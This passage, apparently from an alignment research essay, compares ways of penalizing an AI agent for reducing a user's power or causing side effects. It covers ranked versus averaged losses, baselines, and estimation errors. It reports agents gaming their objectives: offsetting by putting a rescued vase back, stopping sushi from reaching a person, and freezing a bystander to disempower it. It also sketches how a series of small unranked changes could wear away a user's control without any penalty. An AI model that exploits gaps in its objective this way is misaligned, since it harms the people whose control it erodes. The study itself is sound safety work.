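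1. **Charge only for ranked losses.** The agent pays only when the new position ranks strictly below the old one. Swapping boost for no control costs something, while swapping boost for veto is free. The ranking doesn't provide the size of the charge, but the smallest loss across all goals would work without a prior whenever every goal loses something. For boost to no control, this is 0.133.

This rule doesn't catch swaps, in which an agent loses one option and gains another. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Because the agent has exchanged one option for another, an empowerment score might not change, and the partial ranking doesn't count the swap as a loss.

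2. **Charge for anything not shown to be harmless.** An action is free only if the new position ranks at least as high as the old one. Relative reachability already follows this pattern for a limited class of goals, because the penalty is zero exactly when every state is at least as reachable as from the baseline. An average is needed only to set the size of the penalty. In the urn example, this rule charges for swapping boost for veto and also for swapping back.

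3. **Charge the worst loss over a set of priors.** If the set contains every prior, replacing boost with veto costs 0.1, the loss at m = 0. If the mean of m must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the change is free, because veto is better under every prior in the set. The published relative is robust optimisation, which chooses the course of action with the highest minimum return over a set of reward functions. Turner and colleagues did not use it for SafeLife because they didn't assume that they could specify such a set.

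4. **Filter first, then score.** The agent rejects every action that causes a ranked loss and chooses among the rest by an ordinary score. Averages already respect the partial order, so the filter changes the result only when a task reward competes with power. Suppose a task pays 0.5 if the robot takes away a user's boost and leaves no control. The average loss is only 0.2, so a penalty with a weight of 1 allows the change, but the filter forbids it.

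*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a design with this structure, which ranks five objectives in strict priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact term is the average absolute change in a set of auxiliary values, as in AUP. When the agent can keep this term at zero, the weights don't matter, because the average is zero only if no auxiliary value changes.

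Strict filters can rule out too much. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a ban on making the starting state unreachable would prevent an agent from cooking an omelette, whatever the reward, because broken eggs can't be put back together.

5. **Refer unranked changes to a person.** The agent accepts ties and ranked gains in the user's power, refuses ranked losses, and asks about everything else. For boost and veto, it could ask whether the user mainly wants one particular outcome or mainly wants to avoid one. As Krakovna and colleagues report, Zhang and colleagues proposed a related method in which the agent asks its supervisor before changing certain features of the environment. Heitzig and Potham also derive requests for confirmation from their objective. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before acting.

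The agent could have to ask too many questions. If changes in power were ranked as rarely as countries are on the ten-component Environmental Performance Index, the agent would have to ask about 98.5% of the changes.

Discounting undermines the first two designs. In an open grid with a discount factor below 1, inclusion ranks no pair of cells, so a design that penalizes only ranked losses would penalize no moves, and one that penalizes anything not shown to be harmless would penalize every move. Even breaking a vase usually isn't a ranked loss, because it brings the agent closer to a particular broken-vase state that some goal rewards. Both designs work better if the comparison ignores delays and considers only what the agent can eventually do, as the undiscounted version of relative reachability does.

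### Losses that build up over several steps

Suppose the robot replaces the user's boost with a veto, then replaces the veto with a weaker boost that gives the named outcome a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.225. The weaker boost is worth 0.55 + 0.225m.

| Change | Mean change, m uniform | Mean absolute change | Worst loss | Ranked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost to veto | +0.050 | 0.083 | 0.100 | No |
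| Veto to weaker boost | −0.088 | 0.097 | 0.225 | No |
| Boost to weaker boost | −0.038 | 0.038 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Veto to boost | −0.050 | 0.083 | 0.200 | No |

As in the earlier trade from an improved boost to a veto and then to the plain boost, the user ends up worse off for every goal, this time by between 0.025 and 0.05. But a rule that checks each step separately and penalizes only ranked losses applies no penalty.

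Penalizing the worst loss at each step has the opposite fault. If the robot replaces boost with veto and then changes it back, it receives a penalty of 0.1 for the first change and 0.2 for the second, a total of 0.3, even though everything is back as it was. The first penalty is the loss at m = 0 and the second is the loss at m = 1, but no single goal loses both times. Penalizing mean absolute change has the same problem, with a total penalty of 0.167 for the two changes.

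Penalizing the worst loss at each step never makes the total penalty too small. For any single goal, the overall loss can't exceed the sum of its losses at each step, and none of those can exceed the worst loss at that step. An advantage of using a single score is that a plain average makes the total penalty neither too large nor too small if it counts gains as well as losses. A gain of 0.05 then cancels a loss of 0.05.

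### Comparing with a fixed baseline

We can fix both problems by comparing each new position with a fixed baseline instead of with the previous position. If the baseline is the original boost, the weaker boost is a ranked loss however the robot got there. If the robot goes from boost to veto and back, it ends at the baseline, so a penalty based on the final position is zero.

Using the starting state as the baseline creates a new problem, because it gives the agent a reason to stop other things from changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents whose relative reachability or AUP penalty used this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state would be unreachable once the person ate it.

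Measuring deviation from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start avoids this interference, but it can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counted as a deviation at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

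This behaviour, called offsetting, occurs because the agent's penalty shrinks once it returns to the baseline, which is also why a round trip incurs no penalty. Penalizing only ranked losses should avoid offsetting here if the comparison ignores delays. Rescuing the vase takes nothing away, since the agent could still break it later, so the agent has no penalty to remove by breaking it. The undiscounted, decrease-only version of relative reachability avoided offsetting in the experiment for much the same reason.

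AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but can miss delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that includes future effects can penalize the robot for the vase when it opens the door. But once the robot is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. A baseline in which the robot never opened the door gives the robot a reason to close it.

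Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their 2018 paper, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the start. Their 2020 method rewards the agent for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are weighted equally. The agent gets full credit for a task if it can complete it at least as quickly as it could have after doing nothing. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere.

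A fixed baseline also requires a model of what would have happened without the agent, and "doing nothing" may be hard to define. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so almost any other side effect looks harmless by comparison. Heitzig and Potham mention two constraints that correspond to these choices: human power must never decrease over time, or it must never fall below its starting level. They warn that either might be impossible to satisfy.

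### Optimisation pressure

If the objective doesn't penalize unranked changes, an agent that benefits from reducing someone's control has a reason to look for them. The following steps start from boost. The numbers are the probabilities the user can assign to outcomes in any order.

1. Boost: 0.60, 0.20, 0.20
2. 0.41, 0.40, 0.19
3. 0.42, 0.29, 0.29
4. 0.36, 0.36, 0.28
5. 0.37, 0.315, 0.315

No position in this sequence ranks above or below the one before it. Each step gives one kind of user a gain of 0.01 and takes much more from another. After four steps, the user has lost 86% of boost's advantage over no control, whatever their goal. More such steps can bring the user arbitrarily close to no control, and a rule that checks each step and penalizes only ranked losses would never penalize the agent.

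With a fixed baseline, the robot cannot move to the third position, because it ranks below boost. It can still move to the second, where a user who wants one particular outcome gets it with probability 0.41 instead of 0.60. A limit on the worst loss would prevent this. If the limit is 0.1 relative to the original boost, the robot may offer a veto but may not move to the second position, where the worst loss is 0.19. The ranking is still useful because it rules out the weaker boost, which the limit alone would allow because its worst loss is only 0.05.

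Yang and colleagues give an example of agents exploiting what an objective leaves out. They let some assistants freeze the bystander for three steps. With this ability, assistants trained to infer and pursue the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, compared with 58% without it. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had much less reason to freeze the bystander, and disempowered it in 27% of layouts. The choice of objective mattered more when the assistant was more capable.

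### Computation in large environments

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, so it is practical only in small environments. AUP requires only one learned value function per auxiliary reward, which is why it could be used in SafeLife. A partial ranking over all goals requires an inclusion check for each change, which no agent could do exactly with billions of states. An agent would instead have to compare learned values for a sample of goals.

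Errors in those values affect a ranking more than an average. Suppose a change is bad for every goal, but each learned comparison has an independent 1% chance of pointing the wrong way. The agent recognises the unanimous loss 74% of the time with 30 goals, but less than 1% of the time with 500. Adding goals to make the test more thorough therefore makes it nearly useless, unless the test tolerates some disagreement.

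Penalizing the worst loss across goals introduces a different bias, because estimation errors can make a harmless change look harmful. If a change affects no goal at all, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest apparent loss among 30 goals averages about 0.10. The agent would be penalized by that amount for a harmless change. Independent errors largely cancel in an average that counts both gains and losses, so that average becomes more reliable with more goals.

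### Testing a partial ranking against a plain average

A fair test would change only how the agent combines gains and losses across goals, keeping the baseline, learning algorithm and sample of goals the same. The gridworld studies of AUP and relative reachability isolated the effects of the baseline and of counting gains, but they didn't test a partial ranking. Five further conditions would make the results informative.

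1. Tune the strength of the penalty separately for each design, and compare side effects at equal task reward. Otherwise a design could win just by making the agent timid. In SafeLife, AUP agents stopped moving altogether when the penalty was too strong.
2. Measure power for goals that the agent didn't use in training, including goals from a different prior. For the urn, one could train with m uniform and test with most users close to m = 0. The results should include the worst-affected tenth of goals as well as the average.
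3. Include environments where the agent can gain from a series of unranked changes, and repeat the test with more capable agents. If people's losses grow with capability, the agents are exploiting the gaps in the ranking.
4. Measure the agent's power and people's power separately. Yang and colleagues' gridworlds would suit this, because they allow researchers to hold the layout fixed while changing the assistant's objective.
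5. For designs that ask a person, count the questions, and give the plain average the same number of questions about the user's goals.

A plain average should do best when the test goals follow the prior used to compute it. To justify its added complexity, a partial ranking has to do better when they don't, or when the agent is good at finding trades that look acceptable on average but hurt some users badly. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable values are strongly correlated across reward functions, which could explain why one auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife. If this also holds for people's actual goals, the ranking and the average will agree on most changes, and the simpler average will be the better choice.
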